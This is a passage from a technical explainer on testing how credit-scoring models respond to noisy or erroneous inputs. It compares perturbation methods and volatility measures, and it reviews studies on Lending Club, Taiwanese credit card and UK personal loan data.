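$$\Delta x = \varepsilon \times b \times \sigma$$

Here $b$ is the budget, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. About two-thirds of draws lie between −1 and 1, and nearly all between −3 and 3.

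*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) gives summary figures for nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a platform that connected borrowers directly with lenders. The standard deviation of annual income is about $61,600, so a budget of 5 per cent of that produces noise of about $3,080. This is 7 per cent of the income of a borrower at the lower quartile, who earns $45,000, but 3.4 per cent for one at the upper quartile, who earns $90,000. Raw noise scaled to the standard deviation is therefore proportionally larger for people who earn less.

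The standard deviation can itself be misleading. In the same data, the ratio of debt payments to income averages 17.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18.0, but the highest value is 9,999. The mean and standard deviation are consistent with only one such entry, which looks like a code for a missing value. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 8.6, so one entry among 396,030 roughly doubles the noise added to every borrower's ratio. PiML's *Robustness*, part of the manual for a Python toolkit that tests models, cautions against raw noise on long-tailed features for this reason. Niewzwaag and colleagues filtered out implausible values before they ran their tests.

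Raw noise can also push a value out of its possible range. Prakash R and colleagues suggest moving such values back to the lowest or highest value in the original data. For features with many zeros, this raises the average. Suppose a borrower owes nothing on her credit cards and the noise on card debt is typically $1,000. Half the draws are negative and leave her at zero, while the other half give her a debt, so the noise adds about $400 on average instead of the intended zero.

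Features calculated from other features need more care. If a borrower earns $45,000 a year and pays $600 a month on her debts, her debt-to-income ratio is 16 per cent. Raising her income to $48,080 should lower the ratio to 15 per cent. If the tester adds separate noise to the income and ratio columns, the ratio no longer matches the income. It is better to add noise to the original fields and then recalculate the ratio, as the lender's own software would.

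### Correlated noise

Raw noise can be independent for each feature, or it can follow the correlations in the data. For the correlated version, Prakash R and colleagues estimate the correlation matrix, a table of the correlation between every pair of features, and draw the noise for all the features together from a distribution with those correlations. For two features with a correlation of $\rho$, the tester can take two independent draws, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and set

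$$\varepsilon_1 = z_1, \qquad \varepsilon_2 = \rho z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, z_2.$$

If stated income and salary deposits have a correlation of 0.9, a draw that raises one will usually raise the other, so the perturbed applicants look more like real ones. The method only captures roughly linear relationships and would miss a pattern where one feature is high at both ends of another's range.

The choice between independent and correlated noise affects how much the model appears to react. Take the linear model from the previous section, in which the two earnings features each had a coefficient of 0.5 and a variance of 1. With independent noise, the typical change in the prediction is $b\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or $0.71b$. With correlated noise it is $0.97b$, because the two changes usually reinforce each other. If the coefficients are instead 5 and −4, independent noise moves the prediction by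 $6.4b$ and correlated noise by only $2.2b$, because the two correlated changes mostly cancel. Prakash R and colleagues found that correlated noise produced the larger response in all three models they trained on data about credit card customers in Taiwan.

They argue that a tester can usually ignore the correlations at very small budgets, because independent noise then hardly distorts the data. Features as closely related as one month's card bill and the next are an exception. As with shuffling, the choice of noise also depends on the source of the error, and independent noise better imitates a clerical mistake in one field.

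### Noise that adapts to the local spread

In most loan files, incomes are crowded together in the middle and thinly scattered at the top. Prakash R and colleagues therefore offer an adaptive version that adds less noise where the data are dense. They divide the feature's range into bins at its quantiles, so that each bin holds a similar number of cases, measure the standard deviation within each bin and smooth it across neighbouring bins. If $s_q$ is the result for bin $q$, the formula replaces $\sigma$ with

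$$\tilde{\sigma} = \frac{s_q}{\min(\max s_q,\ \sigma)}\,\sigma.$$

Suppose the local spread is $2,000 in the bin around the median income and $200,000 in the top bin. The largest local spread exceeds the overall $61,600, so the formula reduces to $\tilde{\sigma} = s_q$. A 5 per cent budget then adds noise of $100 to the income of a borrower in the middle bin and $10,000 to that of one in the top bin, whereas the raw method added $3,080 to both.

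This is a reasonable way to look for jagged predictions, because a change of $3,080 in a crowded part of the range may move an applicant past thousands of others. But it models mistakes poorly, because people do not state their income more accurately when many others earn a similar amount, and an error of $100 on an income of $64,000 is smaller than most rounding. Using more bins also reduces the noise, since narrower bins have less spread. A tester who uses this version should report the typical change in dollars as well as the budget.

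### Noise on ranks

PiML has a second method for numbers, which it calls quantile perturbation. The program replaces each value with its rank as a share of all the cases, adds a small random amount to the rank and converts the result back into a value from the data. The manual illustrates it with ten cases, some of which share a value:

| Value | Ranks of the cases with that value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
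| 2 | 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 |
| 40 | 0.8 and 0.9 |
| 50 | 1.0 |

A case with a value of 3 has a rank of 0.7. The program adds noise of 0.12, which gives 0.82, and rounds to the nearest rank in the table, 0.8. The value at that rank is 40, so a small change in rank has multiplied the feature by about 13. Noise of −0.12 would have left the value at 3. The case at rank 0.5 also has a value of 3, and noise of +0.12 would not have changed it.

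The method only uses values that already exist in the data, so counts stay whole and incomes stay positive. A single huge value also no longer inflates the noise for every row. On the Lending Club incomes, a step of five percentage points in rank changes income by roughly $3,800 just above the lower quartile and $5,200 just above the median, if incomes are spread evenly between the quartiles. The noise therefore grows with income, as many real errors do.

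When noise changes a borrower's rank, the change in dollars depends on the gaps between neighbouring borrowers, which can be very large near the top of the range. Rank noise can also copy a bad entry to other borrowers. With PiML's perturbation size set at 0.05, ranks move by up to 0.025 in either direction. If the program resets ranks above 1 to the top of the list, about a quarter of the borrowers in the highest 2.5 per cent will receive the highest value. In the debt-to-income column, about 2,500 borrowers would then have the suspicious value of 9,999 instead of one. The tester has to clean the data before using either method.

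### Whole numbers and rounding

Raw noise turns three open accounts into 3.14, which no applicant could have. Prakash R and colleagues round the result to the nearest whole number, so that the test does not penalise a model for its behaviour at values that never occur. Rounding creates its own problem, because noise of less than 0.5 disappears. The following table applies a 5 per cent budget to three counts, using the standard deviations that Niewzwaag and colleagues report:

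| Feature | Standard deviation | Typical noise | Values that change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total credit accounts | 11.89 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Open accounts | 5.13 | 0.26 | 5% |
| Adverse public records | 0.53 | 0.03 | Practically none |

The test never changes the values for public records, so the model would pass on that feature however it used it. Changing 5 per cent of the values would require a budget of about 48 per cent, and even then half the changes to zeros would be lost because the number of records can't be negative. Prakash R and colleagues solve this by inflating the noise for whole-number features, but a stated budget of 5 per cent then no longer describes the noise added to those columns.

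A more transparent approach is to choose what share of the values to change, then raise or lower each of those by one. Sometimes the tester can imitate the error itself. For example, applicants may round their months in a job to a multiple of twelve. Rounding everyone's entry to the nearest year tests the effect of this directly, whereas bell-curve noise would rarely reproduce it.

### Swapping categories

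The categories of a feature such as loan purpose have no natural order, so the tester cannot add a small amount to them. PiML instead selects each case with a set probability and draws a new category according to how common each one is. Its example has three categories that make up 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the data. With the probability set at 0.3, the program selects 30 per cent of the cases, but many of them draw the category they already had. Only about 20 per cent actually change:

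$$0.3 \times \big(1 - 0.3^2 - 0.3^2 - 0.4^2\big) = 0.198.$$

The gap is wider when one category dominates. If 98 per cent of applicants give one loan purpose and 2 per cent another, the same setting changes only 1.2 per cent of the entries. H2O Model Validation, a testing tool that uses the same swapping method according to its *Settings* page, charts the share of values that changed in each feature. According to the accompanying *Metrics* page, this share may differ from the perturbation size. The chart is useful to check before reading any result.

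Frequency-based swaps, like the shuffling in permutation importance, take no account of how different two categories are. Prakash R and colleagues propose a pseudo-distance to keep the swaps small. The distance between two categories of a feature is the gap between their average outcomes, which for a loan model means the gap between their default rates. The tester then rescales each feature's distances so that its two most different categories are a distance of 1 apart. For education, the figures in the Taiwanese data are:

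| Education | Default rate | Distance from "university" |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 25.6% | 0.12 |
| University | 23.5% | 0 |
| Graduate school | 19.7% | 0.21 |
| Others | 7.7% | 0.88 |

To perturb a customer, the program adds up the distances over all the categorical features and keeps only the combinations whose total is within the budget. It also requires each combination to occur in the training data. In a dataset on bicycle hire, for example, the program could not mark a day as both a Sunday and a working day unless the data contained such a day. The tester can also limit the share of perturbed copies that the program accepts, so that some copies keep their original values.

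With three categorical features and a budget of 0.2, the total distance can be at most 0.6. A university graduate can move to "high school" or "graduate school" but not to "others". Sex can never change, because the distance between the categories of a two-category feature is always 1. A married customer can't become single either. The default rates of married and single customers differ by only 2.3 percentage points, less than the 3.8 points between university and graduate school. But this is nearly the widest gap within marital status, so rescaling turns it into a distance of 0.97. The tester can correct for this by giving features different weights.

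A deeper problem is that the pseudo-distance defines closeness by the outcome the model predicts. Two loan purposes with the same default rate count as near neighbours even if nobody would confuse them, and if a model has learned the average default rates, its predictions will change little under most of the swaps the method allows. The method may also exclude the swaps that would reveal a serious weakness. In the previous section, an applicant could lower her predicted risk by three percentage points by changing "business" to "home improvement". If the two groups really do default at different rates, a small budget may exclude that swap, even though she can make it with one click. Prakash R and colleagues acknowledge that their distance may not match real similarity, and they offer it for cases without expert knowledge. A lender that has checked a sample of files can do better by counting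 how often each category was recorded in place of another and swapping at those rates.

The requirement that combinations occur in the training data also has a limit, because it covers only the categorical features. Prakash R and colleagues perturb the numerical features separately. A swap can therefore change a 21-year-old applicant from "student" to "retired" without changing her age.

### Missing and extreme values

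*FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces a rule-based model for tables, includes a test for missing values that randomly blanks out 25 or 50 per cent of the entries in the test data. If a model cannot handle missing values, the program replaces missing numbers with the median from the training data and missing categories with the most common one.

A test of this kind examines the filling rule together with the model. On the Lending Club figures, a borrower who earns $45,000 would have that income replaced by the median of $64,000, a rise of $19,000, while a borrower who earns $64,000 would see no change. The tester should therefore use the lender's own filling procedure. Removing values purely at random is also unrealistic if some applicants leave more blanks than others. Maurino (2025), in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, notes that income and employment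 histories are often incomplete for the self-employed. A more realistic test would remove income from their files more often.

In his own experiment, Maurino damaged 30 or 50 per cent of the training data with missing values, noise and outliers, one feature at a time, and then measured performance on clean cases. This tests how well a model learns from bad data, whereas a fragility test damages the inputs to an already trained model.

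Missing values can also look like ordinary ones. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) lists 35 types of error in tables, including "disguised" missing values, which it describes as underexplored. The debt-to-income ratio of 9,999 is probably an example. A tester can insert the codes the lender's systems use for a blank, such as 9,999 or 0, and check whether the software catches them before the model uses them as real debts or incomes.

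The harshest common test replaces a value with the lowest or highest one in the data. Niewzwaag and colleagues call this salt-and-pepper noise, a name borrowed from images with stray black and white dots. They applied it only to features that an applicant could plausibly change, such as income and card debt. For categorical features such as loan purpose, they substituted another valid category. Maurino's outliers lie three to five standard deviations above or below the mean. The low outliers make little sense for a feature like income, because three standard deviations below the mean is about −$111,000 in the Lending Club data.

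Extreme swaps are good for finding missing safeguards, such as a form that accepts an income of $8.7 million without flagging it. They are less useful for estimating how often a lender will make a wrong decision, because most input errors follow recognisable patterns. An extra zero turns $45,000 into $450,000, and entering the monthly salary in the annual field turns it into $3,750. Both errors are easy to simulate, and if the model fails on one, the developer knows which check to add to the form.

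### Setting the budget from measured errors

Published tests add very different amounts of noise. Prakash R and colleagues use 5 per cent of a standard deviation in their main comparison, while *FlagGAM* uses 50 per cent on the share of entries it perturbs. For the Lending Club incomes, these amounts are $3,080 and $30,800. A lender can instead set the noise by measuring how often its own values are wrong and by how much.

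Error rates have to come from the system that supplies the feature. *Extending GouDa* (Restat, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) examined several databases at one site of a pharmaceutical company. In one, 11.5 per cent of entries were erroneous, and in another 0.1 per cent. Missing values ranged from 0.1 to 6.9 per cent. There is little reason to expect a bank's databases to be more uniform, so adding the same amount of noise to every column would be too lenient for some and too harsh for others.

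The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2013) measured errors in credit reports in a well-known but old study. It had 1,001 consumers look for mistakes in their reports with a study associate's help, dispute any they found and then obtain new credit scores. One in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected on at least one of three reports. Slightly more than one in ten saw their score change, about one in 20 by more than 25 points and one in 250 by more than 100. Noise based on these figures would leave nearly nine out of ten scores unchanged and move a few a long way, whereas raw noise moves every score a little. It would probably still understate errors in the applicant's favour, which consumers have no reason to dispute.

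This difference in shape matters even when the overall size is the same. Suppose a lender finds that 15 per cent of recorded incomes are wrong by exactly $8,000, half of them too high and half too low. The standard deviation of the error is $\sqrt{0.15} \times 8{,}000$, or about $3,100, which is a raw budget of 5 per cent. Suppose also that one refused applicant would be approved with $1,000 more income and another with $6,000 more. Raw noise flips the first decision in 37 per cent of copies and the second in under 3 per cent, while the real errors flip each of them 7.5 per cent of the time. Raw noise therefore greatly overstates the risk for applicants close to the cut-off and understates it for those further away.

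Errors may also be mostly in one direction. National Mortgage News reported on a lender that checked 100 loans, made on the borrower's word about income, against tax records. Ninety of the borrowers had overstated their income by at least 5 per cent, and almost 60 by more than half. For someone who earns $45,000, an overstatement of half is $22,500, which is more than seven times the typical raw noise at a 5 per cent budget, and half of all raw draws would lower the income instead. This shows why a symmetrical bell curve is the wrong default for a figure that applicants state themselves, although one lender's sample of a notoriously lax type of loan can't be used to set a budget for ordinary lending.

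The lender can avoid choosing a curve by reusing the errors that it has found:

1. Start with the random sample of files that staff have compared with payslips.
2. Record the gap between the stated and verified values as a percentage, including the gaps of zero.
3. For each copy of an applicant in the test, pick one of these gaps at random and apply it to the applicant's value.
4. Repeat the test with errors that are half as frequent and twice as frequent, because the sample gives only an estimate.

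Researchers use linked records for the same purpose. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) compares survey respondents' reported earnings with administrative data. Verified values, where they exist, are the best starting point for the test, because stated values already contain the usual errors and the test would add a second set.

### One feature or all of them

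PiML and H2O Model Validation let the tester perturb all the features or only some of them. Adding noise to a single feature shows how much the model depends on that value being right. Because everything else stays the same, the tester knows what caused the response, and the result can help the lender decide whether to start asking for payslips. Adding noise to every feature is closer to testing the whole application process, but the tester can't tell which feature caused a large response.

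The tester also cannot add up the single-feature results to predict the joint one. Suppose a linear model has 20 features, and noise on any one of them typically moves the predicted risk by 0.2 percentage points. Independent noise on all 20 moves it by $0.2 \times \sqrt{20}$, or about 0.9 points, because many of the changes cancel. The total would be 4 points if the noise on every feature moved the prediction in the same direction.

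Perturbing all 20 features in every application is also an unrealistic way to imitate mistakes. If each field independently has a 5 per cent chance of an error, 64 per cent of applications contain at least one error, but more than nine in ten contain at most two. A realistic joint test gives each field its own error rate and leaves most fields in most applications unchanged.

A joint test is still necessary, because some faults appear only when two values change together. For example, a model might add five percentage points of risk when an applicant earns less than $30,000 and has been in her job for less than two years. If an applicant earns $31,000 and has been in her job for 25 months, a small error in only one of these fields will not trigger the increase. If both entries are slightly too low, the model adds the full five points. A test that perturbs one feature at a time will miss this.

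## Measuring the response and finding its source

After the model scores the perturbed copies, the tester must summarize thousands or even millions of predictions in a few numbers, then find which features cause the largest changes. Prakash R and colleagues developed measures for both tasks and tried them on models that predict credit card default in Taiwan.

### Prediction volatility

Prediction volatility is the typical change in a model's output over many small perturbations of the same case. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for case $i$ and $\hat{y}_{ik}$ the prediction for its $k$-th perturbed copy, Prakash R and colleagues define the volatility over $K$ copies as

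$$\mathrm{rPPV}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat{y}_{ik}-\hat{y}_i\big)^2}.$$

The abbreviation stands for root perturbed prediction volatility. Suppose a borrower has a predicted default risk of 0.18, and five perturbed copies of her application score 0.17, 0.19, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.18. The changes are −0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.08 and 0, so her volatility is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0001+0.0001+0+0.0064+0}{5}} \approx 0.036.$$

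If the lender refuses anyone above 0.20, one decision in five flips. Other summaries of the same five copies give quite different figures:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Root mean square change | 0.036 |
| Average change, ignoring direction | 0.020 |
| Median change, ignoring direction | 0.010 |
| Largest change | 0.080 |
| Average change, with direction | +0.016 |
| Decision-flip rate at a cut-off of 0.20 | 20% |

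Squaring gives large changes more weight, so the copy that scored 0.26 contributes 97 per cent of the sum of squares. Without it, the volatility would be only 0.007. That copy alone determines the largest change but barely affects the median.

The largest change is useful for finding rare jumps, but it tends to grow with the number of copies. If the changes follow a bell curve, the largest of five is typically about 1.5 times the root mean square, and the largest of 100 about 2.7 times. A tester should therefore compare models on this measure only if each is tested on the same number of copies.

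Most of these summaries omit the direction of the change, which matters to a lender because only underestimating risk leads to bad loans. When Niewzwaag and colleagues tested models on peer-to-peer loans, random extreme values raised the number of predicted defaults, but deliberate manipulation lowered it, from about 17,232 to 15,947 for logistic regression.

Prakash R and colleagues measure change from the original prediction because comparing the perturbed predictions with the actual outcome would mix instability with ordinary error. If the borrower in the example repaid, her outcome is 0 and the original prediction was off by 0.18. The root mean square error of the five copies is 0.199, only slightly higher, even though the prediction for one of them jumped by 0.08.

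### From one case to a whole portfolio

To compare models, Prakash R and colleagues average the volatility over all $n$ cases and call the result ArPPV:

$$\mathrm{ArPPV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{rPPV}_i.$$

An average can hide a small group of very unstable cases. If 990 borrowers have a volatility of 0.002 and ten have a volatility of 0.20, the ArPPV is about 0.004, the same as if every borrower had a volatility of 0.004, so the tester should also look at the distribution. PiML has a separate test that covers only the worst cases in the test data, and its example code uses the worst 30 per cent.

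For the loss of AUC, the tester perturbs every case once, calculates the AUC of the whole perturbed dataset and repeats this $K$ times:

$$\Delta\mathrm{AUC} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{original}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{AUC}_k.$$

The decision-flip rate of a case is the share of its copies that fall on the other side of the cut-off from the original. It can be high even when the AUC falls only a little. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026), a model chose between two named options, each with its own definition. Swapping the names "negative" and "positive" while keeping the definitions flipped 48.3 per cent of the decisions, but the AUC fell only from 0.826 to 0.758. Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the AUC from 0.938 to 0.232, which means the model ranked most pairs the wrong way round.

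The flip rate also depends on the cut-off. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), several AI models scored the same CVs in seven runs, and the researchers counted how often the verdict changed between runs. They recalculated the rate at every whole-number cut-off from 5 to 95. Flips were most common where many CVs scored close to the cut-off. GPT-6 Luna had the highest rate at every cut-off, with a peak of 6.0 per cent, but which of two steadier models had the lower rate depended on the cut-off. A lender that may tighten its lending should therefore count flips at the stricter cut-off too.

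Two testers can also report different flip rates for the same predictions. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) refits a model many times and defines a patient's flip rate as the share of pairs of refitted models that give that patient different predictions. Under this definition, the five copies above would have a flip rate of 40 per cent instead of 20, because the one refusal differs from each of the four approvals, which makes four of the ten possible pairs.

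### The Taiwan credit study

The Taiwanese data describe each customer's credit limit, age, sex, education and marital status, along with monthly repayment records, bills and payments from April to September 2005. Prakash R and colleagues trained a generalised linear model (which adds up weighted features), a neural network and boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones). They tuned all three on a validation set.

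| Model | Training AUC | Test AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.008 |
| Boosted trees | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.035 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.027 |

The trees predicted best on the test set but also had the largest gap between training and test performance, which could be a sign of overfitting. To check whether this gap was a concern, Prakash R and colleagues made 100 perturbed copies of every test customer. They set the perturbation budget at 5 per cent for numerical features and 20 per cent for categorical ones.

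The published ArPPV values for numerical features under raw noise lie between 0.38 and 0.52. Prakash R and colleagues don't state the units, and the values look far too large to be average changes in a predicted probability at this budget. It is safer to use only the order of the models, which varied with the type of feature and the budget:

| Features perturbed | Least volatile | Middle | Most volatile |
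|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, small budget | Linear model | Neural network | Boosted trees |
| Numerical, 5% budget | Linear model | Neural network | Boosted trees, by a small margin |
| Categorical, all budgets | Boosted trees | Linear model | Neural network |
| All, main budget, raw noise | Linear model | Boosted trees | Neural network |
| All, larger budgets | Boosted trees | Linear model | Neural network |

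On numerical features, the network's volatility grew faster with the budget than the other models' did, and at 5 per cent it had almost reached the trees' level. The shape of the responses probably explains this. A tree model's predictions change in steps, so a small amount of noise can push a customer over one. More noise can carry the customer over several steps, and some of the upward and downward ones cancel out. A smooth curve has no steps to cancel, and its volatility grows roughly in proportion to the budget.

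Permutation importance scores showed that the network was volatile on categorical features because it relied on them more than the other models did. The main budget ruled out changes of sex and swaps between "married" and "single", so the extra volatility must have come from changes in education and swaps between "married" and the small "others" group.

This result depends on which features are kept for training. PiML's example on the same data removes sex, education, marital status, age and credit limit before training a neural network. Without the categorical features, the network could not have had the weakness that put it in last place. The comparison would then be close to the tests on numerical features, where the trees were slightly more volatile.

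Prakash R and colleagues also recalculated the AUC on the perturbed data. The trees and the network lost more AUC than the linear model, but the trees still had the highest AUC, and it varied least between rounds of raw noise. Prakash R and colleagues therefore preferred the trees. The linear model was steadier in most tests but predicted less well to begin with, and the network became unstable faster as the budget grew.

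That is a reasonable choice for these data, because a model can lose more AUC than the others and still be the best one to use. But the comparison uses one fitted version of each model on one dataset, and the differences in volatility between the trees and the network on numerical features are small. Refitting the models on resampled customers would show whether the ranking is stable. Prakash R and colleagues judge that the trees are not substantially less robust than the other models, but they don't define how much volatility would have been too much.

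### Tracing volatility to particular features

Because the trees were the most volatile model when small amounts of noise affected the numerical features, Prakash R and colleagues looked for the source. They lowered the budget to 2 per cent, perturbed all the numerical features and singled out the tenth of customers with the highest volatility. They then used the population stability index (PSI), which measures how much a feature's distribution differs between two groups. If $w_b$ is the share of the volatile customers in band $b$ of a feature and $r_b$ the share of the remaining customers, then

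$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_b (w_b-r_b)\ln\frac{w_b}{r_b}.$$

For example, the repayment record PAY_6 has the code 0 for 88 per cent of the volatile customers and 51 per cent of the others. That code adds $(0.88-0.51)\times\ln(0.88/0.51)$, or about 0.20, to the PSI. Two groups with identical distributions have a PSI of zero.

Under raw noise, the most recent monthly bill (BILL_AMT1) had the highest finite PSI, at 1.51, while age had a PSI of only 0.03. The other five bills also scored between 1.00 and 1.31, and a customer's bills are highly correlated. The PSI shows which customers have volatile predictions, but a feature can score highly just because it is correlated with the one that causes the volatility.

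Four of the repayment records had an infinite PSI, which a single rare code can cause. For PAY_6, code 5 never occurs among the volatile customers and applies to 0.02 per cent of the others, so the logarithm has no finite value. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 600 volatile customers and 5,400 others, in which case that 0.02 per cent is one person. Without that code, the PSI would be 0.85. Testers can avoid infinite values by merging rare codes before calculating the PSI.

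Prakash R and colleagues also trained a small decision tree to predict each customer's volatility from their features. Each split in this partition tree divides the customers into a more volatile and a less volatile group. Unlike the PSI, the tree can find combinations of feature values, such as a large bill with a small payment. Together, the two methods pointed to BILL_AMT1 under raw noise. Under adaptive noise, which is smaller where the data are dense, they pointed to the repayment record PAY_0 and then to BILL_AMT4.

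To separate causes from correlations, Prakash R and colleagues perturbed one feature at a time in all three models. Under both kinds of noise, BILL_AMT1 caused a lot of volatility in the trees, much more than in the other two models. The monthly payments also made the trees more volatile, in line with their greater importance in the trees. Among these payments, PAY_AMT2 ranked high under both kinds of noise and appeared as a split in the partition tree for raw noise. Prakash R and colleagues chose BILL_AMT1 and PAY_AMT2 for closer inspection.

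### Telling a steep response from an erratic one

High volatility is justified if, for example, customers who pay less than a certain amount really do default far more often. Two checks help distinguish this from overfitting.

One is a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as a feature takes different values. The program sets the feature to $v$ for every customer, leaves the other features alone and averages the predictions:

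$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i,-j}).$$

Here $x_{i,-j}$ is all of customer $i$'s features except feature $j$. A single clear slope where volatility is high suggests the model has found a transition, while a jagged line suggests noise. The plot has the same weakness as permutation importance, because it gives some customers bills far above their credit limits. It can also look flat when a feature raises risk for one group and lowers it for another.

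The other check counts monotonicity violations, which are reversals in the direction of the model's response. The tester sorts one customer's perturbed copies by the feature and follows the predictions from the smallest value to the largest. Consider two invented customers, each with an original prediction of 0.24:

| Payment, from smallest to largest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Volatility | Reversals |
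|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Customer B | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.036 | 3 |

Customers A and B have identical volatility. For customer A, a larger payment never raises the predicted risk, which is plausible. For customer B, the predicted risk falls, rises, falls and rises again within a narrow range, which is hard to explain financially.

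Prakash R and colleagues expect a robust model to have at most one violation in such a small range. They describe the count as the number of changes in the second derivative, which measures how the slope changes. Taken literally, this would also count violations in an S-shaped curve that always rises. The sign of the slope is a better guide to monotonicity, and comparing neighbouring predictions also works for trees, whose response is flat between steps.

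For BILL_AMT1, the trees had a jagged partial dependence plot and a number of violations. The neural network learned a similar overall pattern, but its plot was smoother and it had few or no violations. The trees also remained more volatile under adaptive noise, although this noise barely changes the small bills that most customers have. The jaggedness looks like a fault in the trees, because the network captured a similar pattern without it.

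For PAY_AMT2, Prakash R and colleagues conclude that the trees' volatility came partly from appropriate sensitivity and partly from a lack of robustness. The trees' plot had a sharp transition with high volatility around it, as expected from a justified response. But under raw noise, the customers with a volatility above 0.1 also had many violations. Adaptive noise, which was weaker in that region, produced far fewer. The network also had some violations under adaptive noise, but the volatility of those customers was below 0.008, too small to worry about.

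A response without reversals can still be wrong, because a few unusual customers in the training data could have produced a large step at a payment of 2,000 Taiwan dollars. The tester can check whether the step is real using held-out outcomes. Suppose the predicted risk falls from 0.26 to 0.18 there, and the held-out default rates just below and above that payment match the predictions. With 1,000 customers on each side, the difference of eight percentage points is more than four times its standard error, so the step is very probably real. With only 50 on each side, the same difference is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

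Prakash R and colleagues suggest making the trees more robust with monotonicity constraints, which force the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tested such constraints on boosted trees with five public credit datasets and three software libraries. On the two largest datasets, with about 150,000 and one million loans, the constraints typically reduced the AUC by less than 0.2 per cent. Constraints in the wrong direction, such as making risk rise with income, reduced the AUC by between 2.5 and 21.2 per cent.

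The right direction for a monotonic constraint isn't obvious for a feature like BILL_AMT1, since a large bill may come from a customer in financial trouble or from a wealthy one who spends a lot. Constraints also remove only reversals in the model's response. A constrained model can still have a large step, where a small error in the feature can cause it to refuse an applicant.

### Errors in the training data

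A jagged response can also come from the training data. Maurino examined this in a public dataset of 32,581 loans, of which 21.8 per cent had defaulted. After cleaning, he had 28,637 loans with 14 features and used 80 per cent of the loans for training. Besides adding missing values, outliers and noise to single features, he damaged the training data with wrong labels and duplicate rows, again at rates of 30 and 50 per cent. He made more than 80 damaged datasets and averaged the results for single-feature errors over the features.

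Maurino lists ten types of model and reports results for nine. His main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted defaulters who really default) and recall (the share of actual defaulters whom the model catches):

$$F_1 = 2\times\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that separates two groups with a weighted sum of the features, had a precision of 0.969 and a recall of 0.719 on clean data. This gave an F1 of 0.826, the best of the nine. The table shows the F1 scores of six models when the damage affected 50 per cent of the data:

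| Model | Clean | Wrong labels | Duplicates | Missing values | Outliers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.826 | 0.236 | 0.968 | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.001 | 0.962 | 0.832 | 0.911 | 0.882 |
| Random forest | 0.660 | 0.212 | 0.660 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.647 |
| Neural network | 0.666 | 0.296 | 0.663 | 0.029 | 0.631 | 0.614 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.416 | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.384 | 0.357 | 0.351 |
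| Support vector machine | 0.165 | 0.000 | 0.620 | 0.457 | 0.403 | 0.423 |

Wrong labels did the most consistent damage, reducing every model's score even when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. The collapse at 50 per cent is unsurprising, because swapping a random half of the labels removes all their information about who defaulted.

The improvements are harder to believe. Maurino suggests that mild damage to the data may reduce overfitting, as regularisation does. But linear discriminant analysis with 14 features and nearly 23,000 training cases should overfit very little, and copying rows adds no information about borrowers. Duplicates, missing values, outliers and noise all improved this simple model, so the clean run may have differed from the others in some other way. These results are not a good reason for a lender to tolerate bad data.

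The neural network's F1 score fell to 0.0003 when 30 per cent of a feature's values were missing, so it caught practically no defaulters. F1 depends on a cut-off, and the AUC would have shown whether the network had lost its ability to rank borrowers or only needed a different cut-off. Maurino found that damage to the same feature affected models very differently. Logistic regression's score rose to 0.928 with noise in 30 per cent of the incomes, while naive Bayes's fell to 0.116.

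A model that does well in this experiment may still react badly to errors in new applications. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025), which deals with choosing clinical models, instead adds noise only to the features of the validation cases and does not retrain the model. It leaves the outcomes unchanged because wrong labels in the validation data can distort comparisons between models.

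### A stress scenario for UK personal loans

In *Machine learning interpretability for a stress scenario generation in credit scoring*, Bueff, Cytryński and colleagues (2022) deliberately changed the outcomes to imitate an economic downturn. Their data covered 61,239 unsecured personal loans from Nationwide, a UK building society, with 50 features and a default rate of 6.8 per cent. They trained logistic regression and boosted trees on 41,711 loans issued between June 2014 and May 2015. They kept 10,101 loans as an ordinary held-out set and another 9,427, from June and July 2015, as an out-of-time set. The AUC was 0.81 for logistic regression and 0.82 for the trees.

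To raise the default rate, Bueff and colleagues looked for borrowers who had repaid but resembled borrowers who had not. They found each loan's five nearest neighbours and calculated the share that had defaulted, with more weight for closer neighbours. If $c_r$ is 1 when neighbour $r$ defaulted and 0 otherwise, and $d_r$ is its distance, then

$$p = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{5} c_r/d_r}{\sum_{r=1}^{5} 1/d_r}.$$

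Suppose the neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4, and one of those at a distance of 2 defaulted. Then $p$ is 0.5/2.75, or 0.18. Bueff and colleagues relabelled repaid loans as defaults if $p$ fell within a chosen range, and widened the range to make the scenario harsher:

| Range of $p$ | Default rate, held-out set | Default rate, out-of-time set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 9.9% | 9.4% |
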